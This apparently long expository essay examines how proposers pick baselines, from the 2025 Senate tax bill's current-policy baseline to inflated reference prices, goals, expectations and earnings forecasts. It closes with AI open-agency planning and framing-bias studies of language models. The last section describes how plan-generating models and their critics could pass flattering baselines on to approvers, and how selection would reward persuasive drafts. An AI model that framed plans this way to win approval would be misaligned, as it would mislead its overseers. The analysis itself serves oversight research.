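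The press reported the $508 billion saving as both a saving and a cost. Dillard (2025), in *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says*, a Bloomberg article that Fortune carried on the morning of 29 June, described the bill as "costing" $507.6 billion on the current-policy baseline. Later that day, Bloomberg Law's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) used "saving" instead. The later version is right, because a minus sign in the CBO's table means a smaller deficit. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget uses the opposite convention in its own table.

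### What the current-policy figure leaves in

On the Senate's baseline, the bill was expected to save $508 billion even though it contained tax cuts beyond the old ones. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to reduce revenue by $829 billion over ten years and spending by $1,336 billion. On a current-law baseline, the revenue loss was about $4.5 trillion and the spending cuts were about $1.2 trillion, so the spending cuts covered only about a quarter of the loss.

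Switching to a current-policy baseline also removes some apparent savings. The 2017 act lowered some taxes but raised others, for example by limiting how much state and local tax people could deduct from their taxable income. This limit was due to expire along with the cuts. According to an estimate that the Senate Finance Committee (2025) published on 23 June for an earlier draft, continuing the limit would raise $1.1 trillion compared with existing law. If the baseline already includes a continued limit, keeping it raises nothing and relaxing it counts as a cost.

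A proposer therefore can't make every item score better by switching to a current-policy baseline. Republicans gained from the switch because the expiring tax cuts were worth much more than the expiring tax increases.

### Who chose the baseline and what depended on it

Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate's budget committee, also sponsored the amendment containing the Senate's version of the bill. According to the Congressional Budget Office, a budget resolution that Congress had agreed to in April let the chairman adjust the baseline for current tax policy. Graham's adjustment assumed that 26 provisions of the 2017 act would continue. The resolution, *Concurrent Resolution on the Budget for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), includes a reserve fund "related to current tax policy baseline". The Hill reported that Graham also cited section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act as his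 authority.

So the proposer chose the baseline, with permission that a majority of the approvers had given him in advance.

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans had only 53 seats. In return for the lower threshold, a reconciliation bill has to stay within certain limits, and two of them appear in the questions that Swagel answered:

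| Limit on the finance title | On current law | On the Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits in 2025–2034 | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Reduces deficits by $0.3 trillion |
| Add nothing to deficits after 2034 | Adds to them | Does not add to them |

The budget resolution's instructions to the finance committee set the first limit, at $1.5 trillion. In an explainer written before the bill reached the Senate floor, the House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) argued that full extension, honestly counted, would not fit within that amount. They said Republicans would have to extend only a small part of the 2017 act, cut programmes such as Medicaid more deeply, or measure the extension differently. American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* shows a final cost of $3.6 trillion measured against current law, compared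 with the $1.5 trillion instruction.

The second limit was more of an obstacle to making the cuts permanent. Section 313(b)(1)(E) of the Congressional Budget Act lets a senator object to provisions that would increase deficits beyond the years a reconciliation bill covers, and it takes 60 votes to set the objection aside. Making the cuts permanent has a cost in 2035 and every year after when measured against current law, but no cost in any year when measured against current policy.

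John Thune, the Republican leader, raised this objection himself to get a ruling on it. The presiding officer ruled that Graham's amendment did not break the limit, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, appealed. The Senate upheld the ruling 53 to 47 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025). The next day, the Senate voted 51 to 50 for the amendment, with three Republicans opposed and the vice president breaking the tie (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025).

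The baseline mattered because the Senate's rules set limits on the bill's reported effect. With a different baseline, the same bill needed 50 votes and a tie-break instead of 60. The baseline didn't have to misinform senators or change how they felt about the bill. They could read both official estimates before they voted, and probably few were swayed by a number from the other side's baseline.

### The case for counting the cuts as continuing

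Supporters of the current-policy baseline think it better describes what people expect. In the 30 June debate (Congressional Record, 2025), Thune said that Republicans were only "extending current tax policy" and preventing a tax increase of more than $4 trillion. He said that families with incomes below $400,000 would have paid $2.6 trillion of that increase, and that the child tax credit and standard deduction would have been halved. For a family that has planned around its present tax bill, a return to the 2017 rates would feel like a loss, even though the law Congress passed eight years earlier scheduled it.

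Congress was also unlikely to let everything expire. Joe Biden, the previous president, had promised not to raise taxes on people earning less than $400,000, so many Democrats would probably have supported extending some of the cuts.

The usual baseline also departs from current law in places. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires the office to assume that many large spending programmes continue after their legal authority runs out, but not most tax cuts. Renewing such a programme therefore costs nothing on the official baseline, while renewing a tax cut costs its full amount. Someone who wants lower taxes and a smaller government can reasonably object to this difference. To remove it, the baseline could assume that both those programmes and temporary tax cuts continue, or that both expire.

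If the purpose of the baseline is to predict what would happen without the bill, the argument turns on how likely an extension was. Suppose that without this bill Congress would either extend all 26 provisions, with probability p, or none of them. The expected effect of the bill on deficits, in trillions of dollars, is then:

- 3.25 − 3.76p

With no chance of another extension, the bill adds $3.25 trillion to deficits. With an even chance it adds $1.37 trillion, and it reduces deficits only if the chance is above about 86%. Congress could also have extended only some provisions, which would give a result somewhere in between. Full extension is certain under the current-policy figure and impossible under the current-law figure, and neither looks like a good forecast.

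Using p at all raises a further difficulty, because whether Congress extends the cuts depends on the votes of the same senators who are deciding on the bill. A budget analyst outside Congress can treat their behaviour as something to predict. A senator who reasons that an extension is free because the Senate will pass one anyway is partly predicting the vote they are taking part in. This resembles the case of the two AI companies that each count the other's release as inevitable, except that here the same body makes both the prediction and the decision.

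### The case against changing baselines between votes

Schumer called the new baseline "fake math and budgetary hocus-pocus". The more precise complaint is that Congress counted the tax cuts as temporary when it first passed them and as permanent when it renewed them.

Suppose Congress passes an eight-year tax cut that costs 100 a year. Its estimated cost over the first ten years is 800. When the cut is about to expire, Congress makes it permanent.

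| How Congress counts the two votes | First estimate (years 1–10) | Second estimate (years 9–18) |
|---|---|---|
| Current law both times | 800 | 1,000 |
| As permanent both times | 1,000 | 0 |
| As temporary, then as permanent | 800 | 0 |

Under current law, the two estimates add up to 1,800, the full cost of 18 years. Counting the cut as permanent from the start gives a first estimate of 1,000 and shows that the cost continues afterwards. With the mixed method, no estimate includes any cost after the eighth year.

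Congress did something like this with the 2017 act, which it also passed through reconciliation. The expiry dates on the individual cuts lowered the act's estimated cost and helped it stay within the limit on later deficits. If the estimates had treated those cuts as permanent, the act might have broken the limit. Although either baseline can be defended on its own, mixing the two is indefensible because it lets a proposer use an expiry date to lower a plan's estimated cost and then ignore the date when it arrives.

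The 2025 bill repeated the pattern with new tax cuts. House Budget Committee Democrats' *The Republicans' Continued Betrayal of the Middle Class* (2025) objects that Republicans assumed the old cuts would continue but let the bill's own temporary cuts expire. This can hide the cost of extending the new cuts. In the Senate Finance Committee estimate, exempting overtime pay from income tax costs $89 billion, because the exemption ends after 2028. The exemption costs about $23 billion in the 2028 budget year, so extending it through 2034 at that annual cost would add roughly $130 billion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget calculates that making all the temporary provisions permanent could add about $1 trillion of borrowing.

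If a future Congress wants to keep the overtime exemption, it could again count the extension as free. The bill's main tax cuts won't need an extension because they have no expiry date. Both baselines now include them, so a Congress that repeals them will be able to report a saving on either one.

### Was 2012 a precedent?

Thune told the Senate that Democrats had used a current-policy baseline themselves. He said that in 2012 President Obama and his budget official Jeff Zients had used one, called the "alternative fiscal scenario", to make George W. Bush's tax cuts permanent.

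When the Bush tax cuts were about to expire, the Obama administration compared its plans with a projection in which most of the cuts continued. Against that baseline, a deal that kept the cuts for most people and ended them for the richest counted as reducing the deficit. The Congressional Budget Office also published a projection of this kind, called the alternative fiscal scenario, alongside its usual baseline.

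When Congress passed the American Taxpayer Relief Act on 1 January 2013, the Congressional Budget Office's official estimate used current law as its baseline and put the cost at nearly $4 trillion over ten years. The bill did not go through reconciliation, and the Senate passed it by 89 votes to 8, so it would easily have cleared a 60-vote threshold. An alternative baseline helped the administration describe the deal, but it did not lower the number of votes the deal needed.

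The Hill quotes Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the budget committee, as saying that a chairman's power to create a current-policy baseline "has never been used in reconciliation". Dillard likewise calls its use in that process unprecedented. Thune's example is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the comparison itself is illegitimate, but it doesn't address Merkley's narrower claim, which is only about reconciliation.

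### Former prices that hardly anyone paid

Both budget baselines described something real, either the taxes people were paying or the law as Congress had written it. A shop, however, can exaggerate its normal price. If it advertises a television as "was $800, now $300" but hardly ever charged $800, the discount is mostly fictional. Many countries restrict such claims, but a restriction matters less if shoppers already disbelieve them.

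*The Effect of Plausible and Exaggerated Reference Prices on Consumer Perceptions and Price Search* (Urbany, Bearden and Weilbaker, 1988) reports two experiments that used a simulated shopping trip on a computer. Some participants saw an offer with no former price, while others saw it with a plausible or an exaggerated one. People were more sceptical of the exaggerated price. Even so, those who saw it gave higher estimates of the shop's normal price, and thought the offer was better value, than those who saw no former price.

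A claim can change a shopper's estimate even if the shopper mostly doubts it. Suppose a shop sells a television for $300 and claims that it normally costs $800. A shopper who would have guessed $350 gives the claim a weight of only 10%. The new guess is 0.9 × 350 + 0.1 × 800 = $395, so the apparent saving rises from $50 to $95. If the shop had instead claimed $400 and the shopper had half believed it, the guess would be $375 and the apparent saving $75. In this made-up case, the much less credible claim helps the shop more.

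Later research mostly agrees that advertised former prices influence shoppers, though shoppers don't fully believe the savings they imply. *The Discounting of Discounts and Promotion Thresholds* (Gupta and Cooper, 1992) found that people expect to save less than an advertisement promises and are more suspicious of bigger discounts. *Comparative Price Advertising* (Compeau and Grewal, 1998) combined earlier experiments and found that advertised reference prices tend to raise both the price people regard as normal and the value they see in an offer, and to make them less inclined to look elsewhere.

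Most of these experiments measure opinions about an advertisement, often without real money. Ngwe's *Fake Discounts Drive Real Revenues in Retail* examines actual purchases from a fashion company's outlet stores, where the company may never have sold an item at its "original" price. Higher original prices were associated with more purchases, even when the selling price was the same. Some customers may have taken the original price as a sign of quality, much as people infer a speaker's opinion from the words "success rate".

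## Baselines taken from earlier results, targets and promises

A proposer can set a baseline months before seeking approval by announcing a target or making a promise. A shop that makes up a former price on the morning of a sale can be accused of inventing it. When the proposer's plan reaches the approver, nobody can call its baseline invented, because the proposer really did announce it.

Suppose a housing department builds 40 homes in a year. If it had announced a target of 30, it beat the target by 10, which has a felt value of +7.6 on the 1992 estimates. If it had announced 100, it fell 60 short, which has a felt value of −82.6. A department that expects people to judge it on its results should therefore promise very little.

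But a low target makes it harder for the department to get a risky plan approved. In the earlier choice between 40 homes for certain and a plan that produces either 100 or none, an approver with a target of 30 would see the 40 homes as a success and want a 60% chance of getting 100 before putting them at risk. If the baseline were 100, the approver would see 40 homes as a failure and accept a 36% chance, as calculated earlier.

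So the best target depends on what the department will ask for next, which it may not know when it announces the target. The department can deal with this by re-baselining, which means replacing the old target after a bad year and measuring from the new one, as some defence programmes do.

People also set low targets for reasons unrelated to an approver. *Partition at Your Own Risk* (2023) covers 20,133 employees at 18 large firms in a programme with $9.4 million in rewards. The employees chose their own goals, and the rewards were all-or-nothing. Nearly half chose lower goals than a standard model of risky choice predicted. This caution is understandable when a near miss earns nothing, but it makes meeting a target weak evidence of how well someone did.

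### Do people really measure from goals?

The main source for the idea is *Goals as reference points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999). *Goals as reference points* argues that a goal divides success from failure and also produces loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity around it, so the whole value curve moves to the goal.

In their example, Sally and Trish both stop at 35 sit-ups, but Sally's goal was 31 and Trish's was 39. On the 1992 estimates, Sally's four extra sit-ups have a felt value of +3.4 and Trish's four missing ones −7.6. The curve also predicts that Trish will try harder, because she is on its steeper side. A 36th sit-up would be worth 1.7 to her and 0.7 to Sally. These figures apply estimates for money to sit-ups, so only the direction of the differences deserves any trust.

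FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the 1999 work, by Au and Feldman in 2024, and records it as successful. Au and Feldman found strong support for the prediction that people make more effort when a goal is close than when it is far away. They tested several hypotheses, though, and the "successful" label doesn't mean that all of them were equally well supported.

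In a much larger test, *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow, Pope and Wu, 2017) examined nearly ten million marathon finishing times and found that runners bunch just under round numbers such as four hours. Few runners get a prize for 3:59 that they wouldn't get for 4:01, so the round number itself seems to matter to them. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running* (Markle, Wu and colleagues, 2018) asked runners how satisfied they were with their times. Missing a goal lowered satisfaction more than beating it raised satisfaction, as loss aversion predicts. However, part of the difference was a sudden jump in satisfaction at the goal, which the usual value curve doesn't have, and the evidence for diminishing sensitivity was mixed.

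I think the jump means the high-target strategy can still work despite the second finding, which might seem to undermine it because the reversal at a baseline of 100 depends on diminishing sensitivity. If an approver mostly cares whether the town reaches 100 homes, only the gamble has any chance of satisfying them, because the other option is a certain 40. Larrick, Heath and Wu (2009) tested the effect on risk directly in *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making*, and found that people with specific, challenging goals took more risk. None of these people was approving somebody else's plan, and the runners mostly chose their own goals. A committee may care much less about a target that a department chose for itself.

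### Splitting a target and adding more of them

A proposer can also divide a target into smaller ones without changing the total. *Savings subgoals and reference points* gives the example of someone who wants to save $3,000 for a used car and saves $25 by skipping lattes for a week. The $25 may seem more significant if the goal is to save $60 a week. Under the 1992 estimates, the saving reduces the felt loss by 31 when measured from $60, but by 19 when measured from $3,000. Similarly, a contractor who reports on a ten-year project every quarter can make modest progress look substantial, although the approver will also notice each quarter that falls short.

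Having several targets is riskier for the proposer. In four studies, *Multiple Goals as Reference Points* examined how people feel about progress on two goals, such as academic work and fitness. Feelings about each goal separately showed loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. But succeeding at one goal and failing at the other felt worse than the sum of the feelings about each result. If approvers react the same way, a department that beats its housing target but misses its parks target would get less credit for the homes than it might expect. It would do better to announce only the targets it is likely to meet, or to stop mentioning the parks.

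### Expectations as the reference point

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people measure outcomes against what they recently expected to happen. Under their model, a target that nobody believed in may have no effect on anyone's reference point. They apply the model to choices about money in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007).

Their formula adds the feeling of gain or loss to the ordinary value of the outcome. Write m(w) for the ordinary value of having w, r for the expected amount, and μ for the response to gains and losses:

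- total value = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

When people are unsure what to expect, they compare the actual outcome with each outcome they thought possible, like the Moldovan subjects who used the prospect itself as their reference point. Their overall evaluation is the average of these comparisons.

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the model with a person who has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can buy insurance against it for $55. The table shows the gain-loss part, assuming for simplicity that losses count twice as much as gains and that each further dollar counts as much as the last.

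| What the person expected | Paying $55 | Taking the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay nothing | −110 | −100 | takes the risk |
| To pay $55 for insurance | 0 | −17.5 | buys insurance |
| To face the risk uninsured | −32.5 | −25 | takes the risk |

Adding the ordinary cost, $55 for insurance and $50 on average for the risk, doesn't change any of the choices. In the second row, the person already thought of the $55 as gone, so paying it doesn't hurt. In the third, the person was already used to the possibility of losing $100, so the risk is less frightening than it would be to someone who had planned on safety. A proposer with a risky plan therefore has a reason to talk about the risk early and often, until the approver regards it as normal.

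The expectations have to be fairly old for this to work. In the model, beliefs can change at once when new information arrives, but the reference point lags. Announcing 100 homes at the meeting where the committee votes should therefore shift the reference point less than announcing them a year earlier.

The expectations also have to be realistic. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people correctly predict their own behaviour, so nobody can plan to do something they know they won't do. If several plans meet this condition, the person picks the one that feels best overall, given that the plan will set the reference point. Real committees surely predict their own behaviour less well, and Kőszegi and Rabin call the assumption an imperfect first pass.

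They also admit that relatively little evidence existed on where reference points come from. They cite an analysis of the game show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants own a suitcase containing an unknown prize and can sell it to a "bank" for a sure sum. Contestants turned down better offers after a few rounds of bad news. This fits the idea that they were still comparing offers with the larger prizes they had recently expected, and were taking risks to get back to them.

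Later tests of the model have produced conflicting results. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* suggests that this is because researchers assumed that everyone is loss averse. The model predicts that people who give gains more weight than losses will respond to a change in expectations in the opposite way from loss-averse people, so the two groups' responses can cancel out in an average. When researchers separated the groups, the model's main predictions held in an experiment and again in an exact replication. A proposer who raises a committee's expectations could therefore push some members in the intended direction and others away from it.

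### An early offer that beats a better one

If expectations set the reference point, whoever shapes them first has an advantage. *Persuasion of Loss-Averse Receivers Through Early Offers* (Karle, Schumacher and Volund, 2024) presents a bargaining model in which this advantage is large enough to make a fully informed person accept the worse of two options.

A sender (the proposer) can make an early offer, when only the sender knows how good the receiver's outside option is. The receiver (the approver) learns the value of that option before choosing. An approver who cared only about end states would take the better of the offer and the outside option, so the early offer would be useless.

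This made-up example shows how the model's two effects can combine. A builder offers a town 40 homes and a park that the council values as much as 20 homes, so the offer is worth 60 homes. A rival will bid later, without a park, and the council thinks the rival is equally likely to offer 65 homes or 15. The builder knows which it will be but would make the same offer in either case, so the council learns nothing about the rival's bid from the offer. Assume that the council adds gains and losses to the ordinary value, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, and that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains.

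The council first has to decide what to plan on. If it plans to accept the builder's offer whatever happens, it can count on 60. If it plans to wait and take the better bid, it will get 65 or 60, which averages 62.5. But it then spends the months in between not knowing how many homes it will get or whether there will be a park, and each result will disappoint it compared with the other. Those mixed feelings reduce the value of waiting by 14.1 on average, to 48.4. Karle and colleagues call this the uncertainty effect. The council prefers planning to accept because it gives peace of mind early on, even though waiting has a higher average value before the mixed feelings are counted.

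Then the rival bids 65 homes. Switching would bring 25 more homes and lose the park, an improvement of 5 in ordinary value. But the council has been expecting the park, and relative to that expectation the extra homes count as +25 and the loss of the park as −45. The total is 5 + 25 − 45 = −15, so the council stays with the builder. This is the attachment effect, which makes it harder to reject an offer that one had planned to accept. If the council had known about the rival's bid from the start, it could have planned to accept it and would have done so.

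Weaker loss aversion makes the trick less profitable but doesn't rule it out. In this example, the council would stay with the builder even if the rival's bid were worth up to about 12 homes more. If losses counted only 1.31 times as much as gains, the limit would be about 3 homes. Karle and colleagues prove that their main result holds for every degree of loss aversion as long as the receiver is uncertain about more than one dimension, as the council is about homes and parks.

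More disclosure would not help the council, just as it does not help De Jaegher's client. Making a plan too soon hurt the council. If both bids arrived on the same day, the builder would have no head start.

Even accurate information can move expectations in the sender's favour. *Advertising and attachment* (Karle and Schumacher, 2017) studies a monopolist whose advertisements tell consumers truthfully how well a product suits them. This information changes what consumers expect to own, and therefore how much they are willing to pay.

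### Promises that come back to hurt the proposer

In the early-offer model, the sender gains by getting the receiver attached to a plan. Grillo (2012), in *Essays on Strategic Information Transmission*, describes a situation in which the same attachment hurts a sender who lies, so the sender can do better by being honest.

The proposer knows whether a project is good or bad, while the approver considers the two equally likely. The proposer tells the approver which it is, and can lie without penalty. If the approver joins, they make a first investment, learn the truth, and then decide whether to make a second investment to continue or to give up. Grillo's examples include an employer who describes a job to an applicant and a parent who tells a child how talented they are at an instrument.

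Suppose success is worth 100 to the approver, joining costs 50 and continuing costs another 30. A good project always succeeds, and a bad one succeeds 20% of the time. The proposer gets 10 when the approver joins and another 20 if the project succeeds, but loses 40 if the approver continues and the project fails.

An approver without loss aversion would abandon a project after learning it was bad, since continuing costs 30 for an average return of 20. The proposer would keep the 10 and lose nothing, so it would always say the project is good. The approver knows this and ignores the claim. With even odds that the project is bad, joining isn't worth the cost, so good projects never get started either.

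Now suppose that the approver is loss averse, with losses counting three times as much as gains, and believed the announcement. They were expecting to spend 80 and receive 100. When they discover that the project is bad, giving up means a certain loss of the 100 and a saving of 30, while continuing leaves some hope:

- give up: 30 − 3 × 100 = −270
- continue: 0.2 × 100 − 30 − 0.8 × 3 × 100 = −250

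The approver continues, so lying now brings the proposer 10 + 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 40 = −18, compared with 0 for admitting that the project was bad. The proposer therefore tells the truth, and the approver can believe it. The approver continues because giving up would feel worse. The harm to the proposer is a side effect, so this works without anyone being vindictive.

Grillo gives the general condition. Write c for the cost of continuing and p for a bad project's chance of success, with the value of success set to 1, and η for how much gains count relative to ordinary value. The approver continues if the weight on losses, λ, satisfies:

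- λ ≥ c(1 + η) / (pη) − 1/η

In the example, with η equal to 1, the threshold is 2. An approver whose loss aversion is below that would abandon the bad project, and the proposer would go back to lying.

Honesty is possible above the threshold but not guaranteed. If the approver ignores all announcements, the proposer has no reason to make true ones, and this situation can persist. Honest communication can also break down when the approver is very loss-averse and good projects sometimes fail. If a good project in the example succeeds 95% of the time, honest communication requires a λ between about 2.1 and 4.2. Above that range, the approver refuses even good projects. If a good project succeeds 90% of the time, the range almost disappears.

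Grillo also considers an approver who may not discover the truth. This possibility can make the proposer more honest, because an approver who still believes the lie will continue with the bad project, which hurts the proposer even if the approver isn't loss averse. In the example, if the approver has an even chance of learning the truth and gives up whenever they learn it, the lie would bring the proposer −4.

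Another chapter applies the idea to elections. Candidates can claim to be more capable than they are, and voters normally have no reason to believe them. If voters are loss averse, supporters who discover that their party's candidate exaggerated may vote for the other side, because supporting someone worse than they expected feels like a loss. In this model, stronger loss aversion makes honest campaigns possible in more situations.

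### Who pays when the approver sticks to the plan

In both models, the approver learns the truth before the last decision, and loss aversion keeps the approver attached to what they expected. The results differ because this attachment helps the builder but hurts Grillo's proposer. The builder wants the council to stick to its plan and is paid when it does, whereas Grillo's proposer wants the approver to start the project and then abandon it if it is bad.

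In Grillo's model, the proposer is therefore honest only if the loss from failure, multiplied by the probability of failure, exceeds the proposer's combined gains from getting the approver to join and from the occasional lucky success. In the example, the break-even loss is 17.5.

Many real proposers would not meet this condition. A contractor who bills for every month of work earns more when a disappointed client keeps paying in the hope of rescuing the project. The client's reluctance to give up therefore gives the contractor a second reason to exaggerate. An approver who wants honest promises could try to change the payoffs, for example by making the contractor share the cost of failure. Grillo shows that enforceable payments of this kind can make announcements credible when loss aversion alone would not.

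Trust also works differently in the two models. Grillo's approver knows exactly what the proposer has to gain and believes an announcement only if faking it would be unprofitable. The council in the early-offer example can become attached to a park without believing anything false. This makes the council harder to protect, since learning to distrust builders would not prevent the attachment.

### How companies choose the earnings they have to beat

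Publicly traded companies announce their earnings every quarter, and investors compare them with an earlier result or a forecast. Managers have some influence over both.

Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, studied how managers present the earlier result when they announce new earnings. Suppose a company earns $10 million this quarter and earned $12 million in the same quarter last year, of which $3 million came from selling a building. Readers see a fall of $2 million unless the announcement mentions the sale, in which case they can set it aside and see a rise from $9 million to $10 million. The incentive reverses if the company sold the building at a loss, because mentioning a one-off loss makes last year look better and this year look worse by comparison. Schrand and Walther found that managers were more likely to mention a one-off gain from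 the earlier period than a one-off loss. The evidence also suggested that investors judged the new earnings against the benchmark they were given.

When the baseline is a forecast, managers can influence it before the result arrives. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki examined the claim that analysts start with optimistic forecasts and then lower them until the company can beat them. An analyst might begin the year by predicting earnings of $1.10 a share and end it at $0.98. A company that then reports $1.00 has beaten the forecast by two cents, although it earned ten cents less than the analyst first expected. The researchers found this pattern was strongest when the company or its insiders sold shares after the announcement.

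The timing fits the difference between the two models. A manager who sells shares straight after good news takes the profit before any disappointment, like the builder whose offer the council has accepted. Expectations that the company can't meet are a greater risk to one who has to keep the shares for years.

When managers talk a forecast down so that they can beat it, investors seem to discount the result only partly. Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (2002), in *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations*, compared companies whose earnings differed by similar amounts from the forecasts at the start of the quarter. Those that met or beat the latest forecast had higher share returns over the quarter than those that missed it. This premium was somewhat smaller, but still present, when managers had probably talked the forecast down. It may have been justified, since companies that beat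 their forecasts also tended to perform better afterwards.

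## Language models as authors and approvers of plans

A manager who wants a plan approved may try two or three ways of presenting it, while a large language model (an AI system trained to produce text) can write a hundred versions in a few minutes. Another model can read them all and reject most of them.

Drexler's *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems* proposes dividing large tasks among several AI systems in what he calls an open agency. People state a goal in a prompt, and generative models respond with many different plans. Other systems critique and compare the plans and help select one. Others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors check the results and suggest revisions. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans people may be unable to read. He thinks an open agency suits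 long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, while a single system may be fine for driving a car.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes Drexler's open agency model as a set of parts that people can influence and oversee, but calls it a bit ambiguous about which actions count as best. Drexler also doesn't say what the critics should compare a plan with, and he doesn't assign final approval as a separate job. A person or another model could easily do it.

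### Where the baseline gets in

Suppose a town uses such a system to plan its housing. The generating model first introduces a baseline when it summarises its plan. It might compare the plan's 100 homes with the current 0, with the 40 that would follow a rejection, or with the number promised last year. Even without a motive, the model could take its baseline from a document in the prompt or from the way people usually write such summaries.

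The critics then compare the plans. Two summaries may describe the same result as "100 new homes" and "60 more homes than the alternative". A critic that ranks plans by their reported effects would therefore be ranking them partly by their baselines. It could avoid this by restating every plan's effects against a common baseline, but its choice of baseline would then influence the approver.

Finally, someone decides what the approver sees. A screen that shows only the change from last month's forecast omits the end state and what would happen if the plan were rejected, even if the generator and the critics reported both.

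Selection can favour a flattering baseline even if no model is trying to win approval. Drexler expects an open agency to discard most of the plans it generates, and he regards poorly explained plans as good candidates for rejection. This is sensible, since nobody should approve a plan they can't follow, but it also favours the drafts that happen to be most persuasive.

In the earlier forest example, a project that actually saved 100 hectares reported saving about 203 if its developer used the highest of four unbiased forecasts. With 100 forecasts, the highest would average about 551 hectares of loss, and the project would report saving 351. Both figures would probably be lower if a single model drafted all the forecasts, because their errors would be similar.

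Critics could catch this by making their own forecasts, as the independent evaluators of forest projects did. However, Drexler's model separates roles but not necessarily systems, so one language model could fill several roles. A critic built on the same language model as the generator may make the same forecasting errors and be swayed by the same wording.

### Saved or lost

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tests how much wording sways models that must choose between a safe option and a gamble. Its four scenarios resemble the 1981 disease problem. Each puts 600 units at risk, such as people in an outbreak or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third of them for certain, and the gamble saves either all or none. Each scenario has one version that describes what would be saved and another that describes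 the same outcomes as losses. Switching from the first version to the second moves the implied baseline from losing everything to losing nothing.

Seven information cards covered topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. In some runs the model saw no cards, and in others it could choose up to two, three or four to read before deciding. The six models made 11,519 choices. The table shows how often they chose the safe option without cards, and how many percentage points more often they chose it under "saved" wording than under "lost" wording.

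| Model | Safe choices, "saved", no cards | Safe choices, "lost", no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
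| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model leaned strongly in the direction people usually do. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble 16% of the time when the text described what would be saved and 95% when it described what would be lost. A proposer with a risky plan would therefore want this model to measure outcomes against the best one, as prospect theory predicts for people.

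Extra information reduced the gap in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, compared with the same model's gap without cards. But Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to count a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero, and only two of the 18 met this standard. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, the gap grew again as the limit rose from two cards to four.

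The gap may have shrunk because of what the cards said, rather than because informed models pay less attention to wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and only the one on benefits pointed to an advantage. With a limit of three or four cards, the models opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. A model that leaned towards gambling under "lost" wording thus read several reasons not to, which would shrink the gap even if the wording still mattered as much. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so opening them could expose a model to both baselines.

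The prompt format also changed when cards were added, which could explain some of the drop between zero and two cards. Without cards, a model read the scenario and answered at once, but with cards it first chose which to read and answered in a second step. The format was the same with two and four cards, and from two to four the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models and rose by 8 and 30 points in the other two.

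For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described as "400 people will die for certain". Without the outbreak topic, their gaps were at most 3 points. Perhaps these models had learned the usual answer to a textbook problem, or perhaps they responded to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation.

Rewording a scenario also changed the no-card gap, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model, even when the numbers and the "saved" or "lost" description stayed the same. A system that generates many drafts would therefore have plenty of variation to select from.

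Chandramouli and Gernand also did not use the newest models. They ran the tests in November 2026, but the OpenAI versions dated from July 2024 to April 2025. They switched off Gemini's reasoning step and included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

A comparison with 198 students is weak evidence that the effect is smaller in people. Students who opened at most one card chose the safe option in 69% of "saved" decisions and 49% of "lost" decisions. However, they always saw the "saved" scenarios first, and the "lost" scenarios covered different topics.

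### Do reasoning models see through the wording?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on three pairs of gambles and found two clusters. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose by average payoff and were largely insensitive to whether the payoffs were gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more sensitive to this and to the order of the options. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

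This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to approve plans, but the measure needs care. If p is the share of choices that go to a given option, Ge and colleagues define consistency across frames as:

- 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model gets a perfect score if it always chooses the option in the gain version and never in the loss version. This scoring makes sense if the loss version turns winnings into payments, because the option with the higher average gain then has the higher average loss. But the test differs from the disease problem, in which the end states stay the same and a consistent approver should make the same choice twice. Someone who takes a sure gain and then gambles to avoid a sure loss, as prospect theory predicts, would score well. So would a group that split evenly in both versions. This may partly explain why the 360 people in the study appeared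 less sensitive to the frame than the conversational models.

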